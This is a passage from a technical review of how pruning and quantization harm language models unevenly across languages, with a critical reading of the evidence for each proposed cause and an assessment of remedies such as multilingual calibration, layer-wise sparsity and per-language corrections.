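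These results support the explanation that English calibration removes experts Lithuanian needs, but don't prove it. Across all the calibration texts, models that lost more of their Lithuanian routing also lost more accuracy. But among the English-calibrated models, the extra share of Lithuanian routing lost did not predict how much worse Lithuanian did than English. Qwen3-30B collapsed even though its extra share was small. Putting the removed experts back one at a time would be a stronger test.

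Rasymas and Kvedaras pruned each configuration only once, so their error bars don't show how much another calibration sample would change the result. The choice of text can matter, since Qwen3-30B scored 67.4% in Lithuanian after calibration on English Wikipedia, 45 points more than with English parliamentary text. The pattern is still convincing because all four models did worse in Lithuanian with English calibration from either source.

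### Why the production tasks showed less damage

Rasymas and Kvedaras found much smaller gaps in *Prune, Don't Merge*, even though they again applied REAP to Qwen3-30B. They also tested Nemotron and a second method, REAM, which averages low-scoring experts into high-scoring ones instead of deleting them. Only 9 of the 40 comparisons showed a significantly larger loss outside English, and 8 of those were in the task of advertising a web address. The ninth involved merged experts, so deleting experts caused no significant gap in any other task.

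That task is harder in other languages because an answer can fail by leaving the required opening untranslated, as in "This dominio es...", which can't happen in English. After a quarter of its experts were merged away, Qwen3-30B made this mistake in 39.6% of its non-English answers, up from 3.3%. Only 55.1% of its non-English answers passed. Rasymas and Kvedaras estimate that 89.7% would have passed if the model had made the mistake no more often than before.

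Deleting a quarter of the experts instead of merging them cut the pass rate outside English from 92.6% to 76.6%, while the English rate rose slightly. Copying the opening accounted for only 37% of that fall, so some of the rest probably reflects real damage.

Answers entirely in the wrong language are clearer evidence of damage. Pruning half of Nemotron's experts worsened an existing problem, raising the share of non-English requests that received such answers from 14.0% to 25.4%. About nine in ten of the pruned model's wrong-language answers were in English. The problem was almost new in Qwen3-30B, where the share rose from 0.2% to 6.7% when half the experts were deleted and to 10.0% when half were merged.

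These losses may have been so much smaller than in Lithuanian because of the calibration text. It consisted of real customer conversations, about 40% of them in languages other than English, which may have been enough to protect many of the experts those languages needed. Other possible reasons are that the test languages included Portuguese, Spanish and French, which are better represented on the web than Lithuanian, and that three of the five tasks required only very short answers. The study can't separate these explanations.

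### Seven languages with English calibration

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion about English calibration in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a method that searches each layer for the set of experts whose combined output stays closest to the original, then tested it on multiple-choice exam questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian. When pruning was moderate, calibrating with English web text worked about as well as calibrating with text in the test language, but it worked less well when few experts remained.

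The English calibration text came from ordinary web pages, while the text in each test language consisted of exam questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Salim and colleagues found that web text preserved performance slightly better than English exam questions did. That advantage could have hidden some of the performance lost by calibrating in English rather than the test language.

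The tests may also have missed damage. On an English exam test, the unpruned model scored 56.3% and a pruned version 61.7%, which suggests that the unpruned model's score understated what it knew. All seven languages have plenty of training text, and the model never had to write a long answer in them. The team averaged three evaluation runs with different random seeds, but this doesn't measure variation between calibration samples. The paper shows the results by language only as curves, so the size of any gap is hard to judge.

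Removing many experts doesn't have to ruin a model's other languages, as two studies of translation show. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina removed up to 80% of the experts from a model covering 202 languages, with no further training and a negligible loss in translation quality. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) removed half the experts from general language models with a similarly small loss in translation quality, and 70% with a minor one. Both teams chose which experts to keep based on the task the model would later do.

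### Removing the layers that change least

Layer removal raises a similar problem. A popular method measures each layer's block influence, which is how much the layer changes the direction of the activations passing through it:

block influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of the layer's input and output

If the average similarity is 0.98, the influence is 0.02. The method removes the layers with the lowest influence, assuming that layers that barely change their input contribute little to the model's output.

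Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this on three models with 1.2 to 2.6 billion weights. They measured each layer's influence on Wikipedia passages in English, Hindi, Marathi and Tamil. In the later layers, except the last, influence was 21–56% higher for the three Indian languages than for English. English text therefore makes those layers look more dispensable than they are for the other languages.

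The overall rankings were still very similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 between English and the other languages. But pruning removes only the lowest-ranked layers. When the researchers removed six layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the six selected with English calibration included one near the end that would have been kept with calibration in any of the Indian languages.

They then compared English calibration text with an equal mixture of English, Hindi and Marathi of the same total size. They left Tamil out of the mixture to see whether the benefit would carry over to it. The table shows the average rise in perplexity across the three Indian languages, including when the removed layers were chosen at random.

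| Model | Layers removed | English text | Mixed text | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 of 28 | 7% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 of 28 | 89% | 31% | over 10 million % |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 of 26 | 51% | 17% | 199% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6 of 26 | 242% | 133% | over 100 million % |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 1,462% | 2,694% | 430% |

On Qwen and Gemma, the mixture helped whenever it clearly changed the choice of layers, and Tamil benefited too. On Llama, using the mixture meant removing the next layer in place of one of the two chosen with English calibration. This reduced the damage in Hindi and Marathi but made Tamil perplexity about 17 times as high as with English calibration. Both choices were worse on average than random ones, so block influence itself was a poor guide to which layers to remove from this model.

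The choice of calibration sample hardly mattered. The researchers drew five samples for each setting, and the English samples led to the same choice of layers every time, as did the mixed-language samples on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, one of the five mixed samples led to a different choice when four layers were removed, but the average rise in perplexity had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. Another way of combining the languages was less stable with six layers removed, when perplexity rose by 34% with a standard deviation of 7 points. All the samples came from Wikipedia, so other kinds of text might produce more variation.

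### Is removing large parts riskier than removing single weights?

The evidence points more to dependence on the calibration text than to a special risk for other languages. At 25% expert pruning, calibrating on Lithuanian text recovered about 80% of the lost Belebele accuracy, leaving a gap of 3 points. A large gap should have remained if removing experts were inherently much worse for other languages. When Kurz and colleagues instead pruned individual weights with SparseGPT, calibrating in the test language recovered only about 30% of the accuracy lost on two other tests, and with Wanda it recovered almost none.

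These experiments used different models, languages and amounts of pruning, so the comparison is rough. The four unpruned models also answered 74–91% of the Lithuanian questions correctly. A model might have fewer substitutes for a lost expert in a language it knows less well, as the Swahili results suggest. The question is still open for layer removal, because Pandhare and Dhoka's tables don't show how much English perplexity rose.

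Dependence on the calibration text is a risk because most developers calibrate in English. A direct comparison would remove the same number of weights from the same model, once as whole experts and once as individual weights, using the same English and Lithuanian texts both times.

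## Why do rare inputs and less-trained languages tend to suffer first?

Compression harms some languages more than others even when it uses no calibration text, so English calibration text can't fully explain the difference. When Chimoto and colleagues simply rounded Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, perplexity rose by 11% in French and 14% in English, but by 33% in Igbo and 42% in Hausa. The exact figures are uncertain because some of the study's dense scores look doubtful. Researchers have proposed several other causes, many of which build on a pattern first studied in image models.

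### Pictures on which pruned and dense models disagree

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 dense image classifiers and 30 more for each compression setting. They called a test picture a pruning identified exemplar, or PIE, if the dense models' most common answer differed from the compressed models' most common answer. The table shows results for ImageNet, which has 50,000 test pictures in 1,000 classes. The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

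| Version | Accuracy | PIEs | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.7% | | |
| 30% sparse | 76.5% | 1,819 | 68 |
| 50% sparse | 75.9% | 2,193 | 170 |
| 70% sparse | 75.0% | 3,073 | 372 |
| 90% sparse | 72.6% | 5,136 | 637 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.7% | 2,019 | 58 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.5% | 2,093 | 119 |

The dense models already did poorly on the PIEs, classifying 39.8% of a sample correctly, compared with 81.2% of other pictures. In a study of why, 85 people described 1,230 pictures without knowing which were PIEs. Classifying the picture required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, for 43.6% of the PIEs and 8.9% of the others. Several objects appeared in 59.2% of the PIEs and 39.5% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the PIEs and 8.9% of the others. Blur and similar damage was about equally common in both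 groups.

These results show that PIEs are often ambiguous, but ambiguous inputs are not necessarily rare. Hooker and colleagues also conclude that pruning hurts the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare in the training data. Part of their evidence is that uncommon attributes were over-represented among the PIEs in a collection of celebrity photographs.

Many PIEs probably have little to do with compression. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a classifier, yet it produced 2,019 PIEs, more than 30% pruning did. The team trained separate models for each setting, so the usual answer for those pictures probably varies between groups of models even without compression. Chance alone should also make about 50 of the 1,000 classes look affected. The evidence of selective damage is therefore strong at 70% and 90% sparsity but weak for mild compression.

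Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested rarity more directly, using chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. In the X-ray set, the most common label had 44,625 training pictures and the rarest had 88. As pruning removed more weights, performance generally fell earlier and further on rarer conditions. This happened with all four pruning methods, including one that removed weights at random, so the way a method ranks weights can't be the only cause. The link with rarity is still a correlation and doesn't show that rarity is the cause, because rare conditions may also be harder to recognise.

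### Gradients and curvature

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a mathematical explanation. It starts from a model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For a group of examples a, the gradient g shows how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and the curvature H shows how fast the gradient itself changes. If compression changes the weights by Δ, then for small changes

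change in loss of group a ≈ g_a · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H_a Δ

The first term is the gradient times the weight change, and the second is half the curvature term. Tran and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the damage:

change in loss of group a ≤ ‖g_a‖ × ‖Δ‖ + ½ λ_a × ‖Δ‖² + smaller terms

where λ_a is the group's largest curvature in any direction. Every group experiences the same Δ, so differences in damage must come from the gradient and the curvature.

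Training ideally ends where the gradient over all the data is zero. The gradients of individual groups don't have to be zero, provided that they cancel out. *Disparate Impact on Group Accuracy of Linearization for Private Inference* (2024) gives a short proof of what follows for two groups with n_a and n_b examples:

n_a × g_a + n_b × g_b = 0, so ‖g_b‖ = (n_a / n_b) × ‖g_a‖

If group a has nine times as many examples as group b, group b's gradient is nine times as large as group a's. Tran and colleagues also show that a group's gradient tends to be larger when the model makes larger errors on that group. Curvature depends partly on the model's confidence. For a two-way choice, it includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one answer. This factor is 0.25 when the model is completely unsure and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

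Suppose a model has a single weight and 1,000 training examples, 900 in English and 100 in Swahili. At the end of training, the average gradient is −0.02 per English example and 0.18 per Swahili example. The totals cancel out because 900 × 0.02 = 100 × 0.18. The model is less sure of its Swahili answers, so the curvature is 1 for English and 4 for Swahili. The table shows what happens when compression moves the weight by 0.1 in either direction.

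| Weight change | English loss | Swahili loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | −0.002 + 0.005 = +0.003 | +0.018 + 0.020 = +0.038 | +0.0065 |
| −0.1 | +0.002 + 0.005 = +0.007 | −0.018 + 0.020 = +0.002 | +0.0065 |

The average loss rises by the same amount in both cases, so it doesn't show that the first change is much worse for Swahili. The second change hurts Swahili less than English because the gradient term can be negative. The upper limit leaves out this possibility because it uses the worst direction for each group. If compression pushes weights up as often as down, the gradient terms average out, leaving curvature terms of 0.020 for Swahili and 0.005 for English.

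Tran and colleagues checked the theory on photographs of faces. White people made up 42% of the examples, and the model's accuracy on them stayed steady or rose as sparsity increased. A mixed group labelled "Others" made up 7%, started with larger gradients and lower accuracy, and lost much more accuracy. The researchers also trained models to have similar losses for every group, which evened out the gradients and usually narrowed the accuracy gaps after pruning.

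Several assumptions limit how far the theory applies to language models. The link between group size and gradient holds for two groups, but with a hundred languages the gradients only have to cancel in total, so a small language could have a small gradient. The theory also assumes that the loss has reached a minimum, but developers may stop training a large model well before then. Most importantly, the approximation works only for small changes to the weights. At 2 bits or very high sparsity, the terms it leaves out can be larger than the ones it keeps.

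### Narrow margins

A simpler explanation, which Bukhari and colleagues suggested for robot-control models, is that compression mostly changes answers with a small margin, or lead over the runner-up. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested this on quantized reward models, which score how good an answer is. If compression shifts margins by amounts that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an answer with margin m should change with probability

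Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer with a margin of 3σ should change 0.1% of the time, one with a margin of 1σ 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.5σ 31% of the time. The results stayed close to this curve. In all 30 combinations of model and rounding method, at least 88.9% of the changed answers had margins below 2σ.

In other experiments, too, the answers that changed tended to be those the model was less sure of. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), a model gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions. Those questions accounted for 86% to 100% of the changed answers, depending on the number format. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that on MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Rounding to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its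 right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

Narrow margins could also explain why compression changes more of a model's decisions on unfamiliar data. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a model with 421 million weights that chooses between named options. Rounding to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on data like its training data and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. Deleting six layers changed 0.9% and 9.1%, respectively. However, the uncompressed model was close to guessing on the public questions, so many of the changes there may have replaced one guess with another.

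The margin explanation works better for mild compression than for severe damage. Khan and Tiwari used margins to predict what share of decisions would change. Their predictions were within 1.1 percentage points for rounding but off by up to 9.0 points for methods that removed layers or weights. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that margins predicted which answers changed when 8-bit rounding worked well, but that conversions that worked poorly changed confident answers too.

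All this evidence is correlational. The researchers compressed the models, but they only measured the margins and didn't widen them to see whether fewer answers changed. The evidence also doesn't compare languages. A model probably has narrower margins in a language it learned less well, but someone would have to measure the margins in each language and check whether they predict how much performance the model loses there after compression.

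### Does each language depend on a few neurons?

Compression could also harm one language in particular by damaging neurons (intermediate values inside an MLP layer) used mainly for that language. Researchers have tested the importance of such neurons by switching them off, though these experiments used uncompressed models.

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that move text in other languages towards a representation shared with English. Normally, a model's activations for a sentence and its translation are more alike than those for two unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 of the neurons they identified in Llama 3 8B, 0.2% of the model's total, sharply reduced that difference, while switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

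The effect on test scores is less selective. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) chose neurons in Llama 2 7B by how much they contributed to the model's output in each language. The table shows accuracy on three multiple-choice tests with four options per question.

| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
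| Chosen for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random, same number as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Switching off the Vietnamese neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also lowered English accuracy by 10.6 points. Switching off the neurons chosen for Chinese hurt Chinese less than switching off random ones. Switching off neurons chosen only because they were active in a language had almost no effect. Better selection may help, since *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method does up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the intended language as earlier methods.

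It is also unclear whether less-trained languages have fewer neurons of their own. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found more language-specific neurons for Persian and Danish than for English. Having more of these neurons might even make a language more vulnerable, if English calibration text makes them look unimportant. The strongest support from compressed models is the loss of Lithuanian after expert pruning, but an expert is far larger than a neuron.

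*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that rare abilities disappear first. The study used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. It trained one on the dense model and another on the pruned model, and counted a feature as surviving if it had a close match after pruning. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent.

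A feature may survive in this sense even if the model can no longer use it. With Wanda at 50% sparsity, 65% of the rarest features survived even though perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. Features that survived also had no more effect on the output than those that didn't. The method might also favour rare features, because both autoencoders seem to have started from the same random seed. Features that are rarely active change less in training, so they could match because they stayed close to that shared starting point.

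### Finer splitting into tokens

Tokenizers often cut words in less-trained languages into more pieces, which gives a compressed model more chances to make a mistake. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a one-token word is correct 99% of the time and a four-token word 96% of the time. The real difference may be smaller, because the later pieces of a word are often easy to predict.

*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* suggests that the way the tokenizer splits Russian words is one reason the smaller Qwen 3.5 model fell from 23.6% to 7.5% on Russian exam questions at 4 bits. But splitting alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because models in one family usually share a tokenizer and the larger model's Russian score rose from 61.2% to 62.8%. The smaller model's 7.5% was also below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that some of its answers were invalid.

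Studies of uncompressed models give mixed evidence on whether splitting words into more tokens hurts performance. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy in all 50 pairings of ten models and five subjects, though the link was statistically significant in only 24. Languages with more tokens per word also usually have less training text, which could explain the correlation. *TokEval* (2026) changed the tokenizer and found that finer splitting went with slightly worse prediction in the languages the models were trained on. However, building the tokenizer from 6 languages instead of 30 improved average prediction over a wider set that included untrained languages. A direct test of whether finer splitting increases the damage from quantization would train the same model with two tokenizers and then quantize both.

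### Outlier activations

Compression could also harm some languages more than others if their outlier activations differ, since these activations magnify errors in the weights. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found a correlation above 0.97 between a layer's quantization error and how much its channels varied in size, after excluding a few extreme layers, but the researchers did not compare languages. In their AWQ experiment, Lin and colleagues intervened on the channels with the largest activations, but their results don't show whether outliers cause the differences between languages.

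Chimoto and colleagues found the same top outlier channel with every calibration language, so the available comparisons don't suggest that each language has its own outliers. *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that internal features in Gemma-2-2B were up to 26% less active for less-resourced languages, which also had lower scores. Weaker activity might lead a pruning method to undervalue the weights those languages use, but this finding, too, is a correlation from an uncompressed model.

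### Why moderate pruning sometimes helps

None of these explanations implies that compression must harm a language with little data. In Tran and colleagues' theory, the gradients cancel out on the training data, but a model that has memorised a small training set may have a large gradient on new text. If that gradient is 0.4 and the curvature is 4, moving the weight by −0.1 changes the loss on new text by −0.04 + 0.02 = −0.02, an improvement. Moving it by −0.3 raises the loss by −0.12 + 0.18 = 0.06.

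A small change can therefore help even when a larger one in the same direction does harm. This matches the results for small translation models, which improved on unfamiliar text at moderate sparsity but not at the highest levels. This match doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause, because the calculation holds for any cause that produces a suitable gradient on new text.

### Why well-trained languages can lose as much

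*The Multilingual Quantization Tax* found that 4-bit rounding lowered Gemma 4 E4B's score by 4.3 points on English exam questions and 3.9 points on Hindi ones. Qwen 3.5 4B lost 3.6 points in Chinese, one of its main languages, but nothing in English. Each change has a standard error of almost 3 points if the scores before and after rounding are independent, so these results are too imprecise to show whether the true losses were equal. Scores in languages that a model knows less well may also have less room to fall, because they start closer to what random guessing would give.

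Extensive training might also make a model more sensitive to rounding. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) compared models of several sizes trained on different amounts of text and found that rounding did more damage to those trained on more. It suggests that these models pack more information into each weight. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern and adds that weights still change a lot early in training, so the model has to tolerate such changes.

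A later experiment suggests that the amount of training text may matter less than how developers reduce the learning rate (the size of the training steps). *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) trained a model with 160 million weights in runs of 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. The 4-bit error was about the same at the end of each run, after the learning rate had come down.

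All three studies varied the training of whole models, not the share of one language within a model. Training the same model with different amounts of Swahili text, then compressing each version, would show whether compression harms a model's performance in a language more or less when it has trained on more text in that language.

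## Can the losses be prevented or repaired?

Several methods reduce the losses, but none restores a heavily compressed model to the dense model's level in every language. Some change the calibration text or the rule for choosing weights. Others retrain the model or add a small correction after compression. Papers usually report the gain over another compressed model, so the remaining gap to the dense model is easy to miss.

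### Calibration text in proportion to the training data

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Brain Surgeon*, divide the calibration text between languages in the same proportions as the model's training data. SparseGPT and GPTQ rely on the matrix H = XXᵀ, and for a multilingual model this is a sum with one part per language:

H = H₁ + H₂ + ... + Hₙ

A language with more training text contributes more to the sum, so a calibration sample with the same proportion of each language as the training set should approximate the H of the whole set.

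The team tested this on BLOOM-7b1, a multilingual model whose training mixture is public. Of the 256 calibration passages, 87 were in English, 47 in simplified Chinese and 37 in French, and each of the ten smallest languages had one. The table shows average perplexity over 20 languages and an extra English test. The dense model averaged 20.1.

| Method | English text only | Proportional mixture | Equal mixture |
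|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, 50% sparsity | 64.7 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparsity | 59.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 31.2 | 24.3 | 23.2 |

The proportional mixture prevented 86% of the rise in perplexity with Wanda, 91% with SparseGPT and 62% with GPTQ. In Gujarati, which had a single passage, Wanda raised perplexity from 21.5 to 184.6 when calibrated on English text and to 30.8 when calibrated on the mixture. Much of the benefit came from not relying on English. Even calibrating Wanda only on Igbo, the language with the least training text, gave an average perplexity of 34.4.

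Accuracy had less room to improve, since the dense model averaged 57.6% over 30 combinations of task and language and the English-calibrated versions averaged about 55.5%. The proportional mixture added 0.1 points with Wanda and 0.8 with SparseGPT. Zeng and colleagues report a gain of 1.5 points with GPTQ, but the gain is about 0.8 points when calculated from their individual scores, which average 56.3% rather than the 57.1% in their summary.

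The exact proportions don't seem to matter much. The equal mixture had lower perplexity than the proportional mixture with all three methods, and their accuracy differed by no more than 0.3 points with the two pruning methods. Developers who don't know a model's training mixture can therefore use equal shares.

### Pruning shared layers less

A channel can be important in one language but look unimportant when Wanda combines its activations across all languages. Choenni and Titov's M-Wanda is designed to protect such channels. It also prunes some layers less than others. Their Wanda baseline already uses multilingual calibration text, so multilingual calibration alone would not explain any gain over it.

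M-Wanda first estimates how much each layer does for several languages at once:

layer importance = average correlation between languages × sum of correlations within each language

Each correlation compares the layer's average activations on two sets of text. The second factor lowers the importance of layers whose activations are noisy even within one language. The method rescales the importance c to keep overall sparsity at its target, then gives layer n a sparsity of 1 − cₙ. With a target of 50%, layer sparsity in Llama 3 8B could range from 46% to 54%.

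It then changes the score of each weight:

VARⱼ = variance of channel j's average activation between languages / average variance within a language

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × (‖Xⱼ‖ + λ × VARⱼ) × P(|Xⱼ| > ε)

Here λ controls how much the variation counts, and P is how often the activation exceeds a tiny threshold ε. Suppose one channel's activation averages 2 in each of four languages, and another's averages 1, 1, 1 and 5. Both average 2 overall, but the variance between languages is 0 for the first and 3 for the second, so the second gets a higher score. The factor P lowers the scores of channels that vary a lot but are rarely active.

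At 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B had an average perplexity of 18.57 when pruned with M-Wanda and 19.59 when pruned with Wanda. The unpruned model's was 11.38, so M-Wanda prevented about 12% of the rise. On 15 languages absent from the calibration text, including Swahili, Tamil and Zulu, M-Wanda reduced perplexity from 20.09 to 18.98. It also raised average accuracy on six tasks from 56.6% to 57.8%. M-Wanda had lower perplexity than Wanda with each of three calibration samples, so the improvement is probably real.

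Almost all of the improvement came from varying the sparsity between layers, which alone brought perplexity down to 18.61. The new weight score lowered it by only another 0.04, far less than the variation between calibration samples. The score helped more on the 1-billion-weight model, where it lowered perplexity from 60.50 to 59.56. There is little evidence that protecting language-specific channels helped the larger model.

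### Retraining on what the model has lost

DRPruning removes layers, heads and other large parts, then retrains the model with more text from the domains that are furthest behind. Deng and colleagues base it on distributionally robust optimisation, which looks for the weights θ that make the worst allowed mixture of domains as good as possible:

minimise over θ: max over q of Σ qᵢ × lossᵢ(θ)

where qᵢ is domain i's share of the mixture. Some text is harder to predict than other text, so the method compares each loss with a forecast of what the model can reach by the end of training. For example, a domain with a loss of 2.0 and a forecast of 1.6 gets more text than one with a loss of 2.5 and a forecast of 2.4. Limits on the shares stop one difficult domain from taking over.

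The unpruned Llama2-7B averaged 58.3% on 15 English tasks. After pruning to 2.7 billion weights and retraining, it scored 50.7% with an earlier method of adjusting the data and 51.6% with DRPruning, which closed about an eighth of the gap the earlier method had left.

For the multilingual test, the team used eight languages and Qwen2 models. The table shows average task scores for some of the languages.

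| Model | English | Turkish | Thai | Average of all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 1.5B | 61.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 49.4 |
| Dense 1.5B, trained further with the earlier method | 62.2 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 50.9 |
| Dense 1.5B, trained further with DRPruning | 61.7 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 52.4 |
| 7B pruned to 1.8B, retrained with DRPruning | 60.4 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 51.9 |

DRPruning's gain of 1.5 points over the earlier method came from further training of an unpruned model, so it doesn't show how well DRPruning repairs pruning damage. About 80% of the gain came from Turkish, which made up 19.9% of the training text with DRPruning and 0.8% with the earlier method. The pruned model had more weights than the dense 1.5-billion-weight model trained in the same way, but scored slightly lower.

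Retraining can also help languages that are missing from the new data. *IteRABRe* (2025) removed blocks of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B and retrained the pruned models on English text. Scores in other languages generally rose too, but by very different amounts. For models that only need to translate, a little retraining can recover much of the loss. Martin and colleagues retrained a heavily pruned gpt-oss-20b on 10,000 samples and recovered more than half of the lost translation quality, though the model remained noticeably worse than the unpruned one.

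### Training that discounts shortcuts

For unfamiliar data, the best-tested remedy changes what the model learns while the software prunes it. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, first train a small model that sees only a known shortcut, such as how many words two sentences share. During training, they combine its probabilities with the main model's:

combined probabilities = softmax(log p_main + log p_shortcut)

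Suppose the main model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. Its loss would normally be 0.69. If the shortcut gives the right answer a probability of 90%, the combined loss is 0.11, so the main model learns little from the example. If the shortcut gives the right answer a probability of 10%, the combined loss is 2.30. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

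The team tested BERT on the same three tasks as Du and colleagues. At up to 70% sparsity, the pruned models kept at least 95% of the dense model's performance on familiar data and did better than ordinary fine-tuned BERT on unfamiliar data. This worked even when pruning only removed some weights and left the rest unchanged, so the ordinary model already contained a less biased one. At 90% sparsity, the results were poor.

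In Liu and colleagues' experiments, even ordinary pruning slightly improved the results on HANS and PAWS, whereas Du and colleagues found losses. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues pruned models that had already been fine-tuned and then trained them for longer. Liu and colleagues' remedy also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Du and colleagues avoid this requirement by using their pruning-based measure of how hard each example is, but they apply their remedy to distillation.

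### Correcting a 3-bit model one language at a time

Recalibrating means compressing the model again from the original weights. Thomas instead leaves the compressed model as it is and adds a small correction for each language. If W_q is a layer's quantized matrix and x its input, the corrected output for language ℓ is

y = W_q x + ½ A_ℓ B_ℓ x

A_ℓ has two columns and B_ℓ has two rows, so for a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, they hold 8,192 numbers in total, compared with 4.2 million in the matrix itself. Each language adds 0.12% to the model's weights, about 7 megabytes. Thomas trained each correction on 256 passages of web text in under 20 minutes on one GPU. Choosing the right correction requires knowing the input's language, and the method doesn't handle text that mixes languages.

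The starting models were Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ using English calibration data. The table shows each model's perplexity divided by the dense model's, before and after correction, and the share of the perplexity increase that the correction removed.

| Language | Qwen, 3 bits | Qwen, corrected | Removed | Llama, 3 bits | Llama, corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
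| English | 1.35 | none | | 1.39 | none | |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.39 | 36% | 1.66 | 1.32 | 52% |
| French | 1.64 | 1.40 | 38% | 1.71 | 1.33 | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12 | 1.48 | 57% | 2.39 | 1.39 | 72% |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 1.40 | 71% | 2.89 | 1.44 | 76% |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 1.30 | 83% | 2.14 | 1.36 | 69% |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 1.62 | 70% | 2.79 | 1.49 | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49 | 1.63 | 75% | 3.00 | 1.47 | 77% |
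| Arabic | 4.37 | 1.71 | 79% | 3.65 | 1.53 | 80% |

The correction removed 70–80% of the rise in perplexity in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, and 36–54% in French and Spanish. The percentages were lower in French and Spanish partly because those languages had less damage to repair. After correction, perplexity in every language was 1.3 to 1.7 times the dense model's, close to the uncorrected English figures. The method therefore removed most of the extra damage outside English but left some damage in every language.

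On Qwen, a single correction trained on four languages together did about as well on average as a separate correction for each language. It removed 3 to 9 percentage points less of the rise in Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but 16 points more in French. For languages close to English, 256 passages may be too few to train a separate correction.

Some of the improvement may come from extra training on text similar to the test passages rather than from repair. The training and test passages came from the same web collections, and more training on that kind of text could lower even the dense model's perplexity. Giving the dense model the same training would show how much its perplexity falls.

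### Why did accuracy recover less than perplexity?

On translated exam questions, the corrections recovered an average of 28% of the lost accuracy on Qwen but only 17% on Llama, even though they reversed more of Llama's rise in perplexity. Qwen's accuracy in Korean, for example, rose from 28.1% to 35.9%, still well below the dense model's 50.0%.

Thomas attributes this to where the errors occur. In Qwen, the largest errors were between layers 18 and 30 of 36. In Llama, they were between layers 7 and 14 of 28, so many later layers worked with damaged input. In this explanation, a correction late in the network can fix the choice of the next word but can't restore information that earlier layers have distorted.

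To test the idea, Thomas corrected only half of each model's layers. On Llama, correcting the first half removed about 10 percentage points more of the rise in perplexity than correcting every layer, which supports the view that the early layers matter most for perplexity. But correcting the first half recovered only 9.5% of the lost accuracy, compared with 17% when every layer was corrected. If early errors were the main reason for the lost accuracy, correcting them should have helped more. In this experiment, correcting every layer also removed only about 20% of the rise in Chinese perplexity, compared with more than 70% in the main results, and this difference is unexplained.

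A simpler explanation is that a short sample of web text can teach a damaged model which words usually follow one another, but can't restore much of the knowledge needed for an exam. Calibration in the target language similarly improved perplexity a lot but accuracy only a little.

The method also helped less on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it recovered only 8.5% of the accuracy lost in languages other than English. A larger correction with longer training lowered the scores in every language.

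### Rounding again for every prompt

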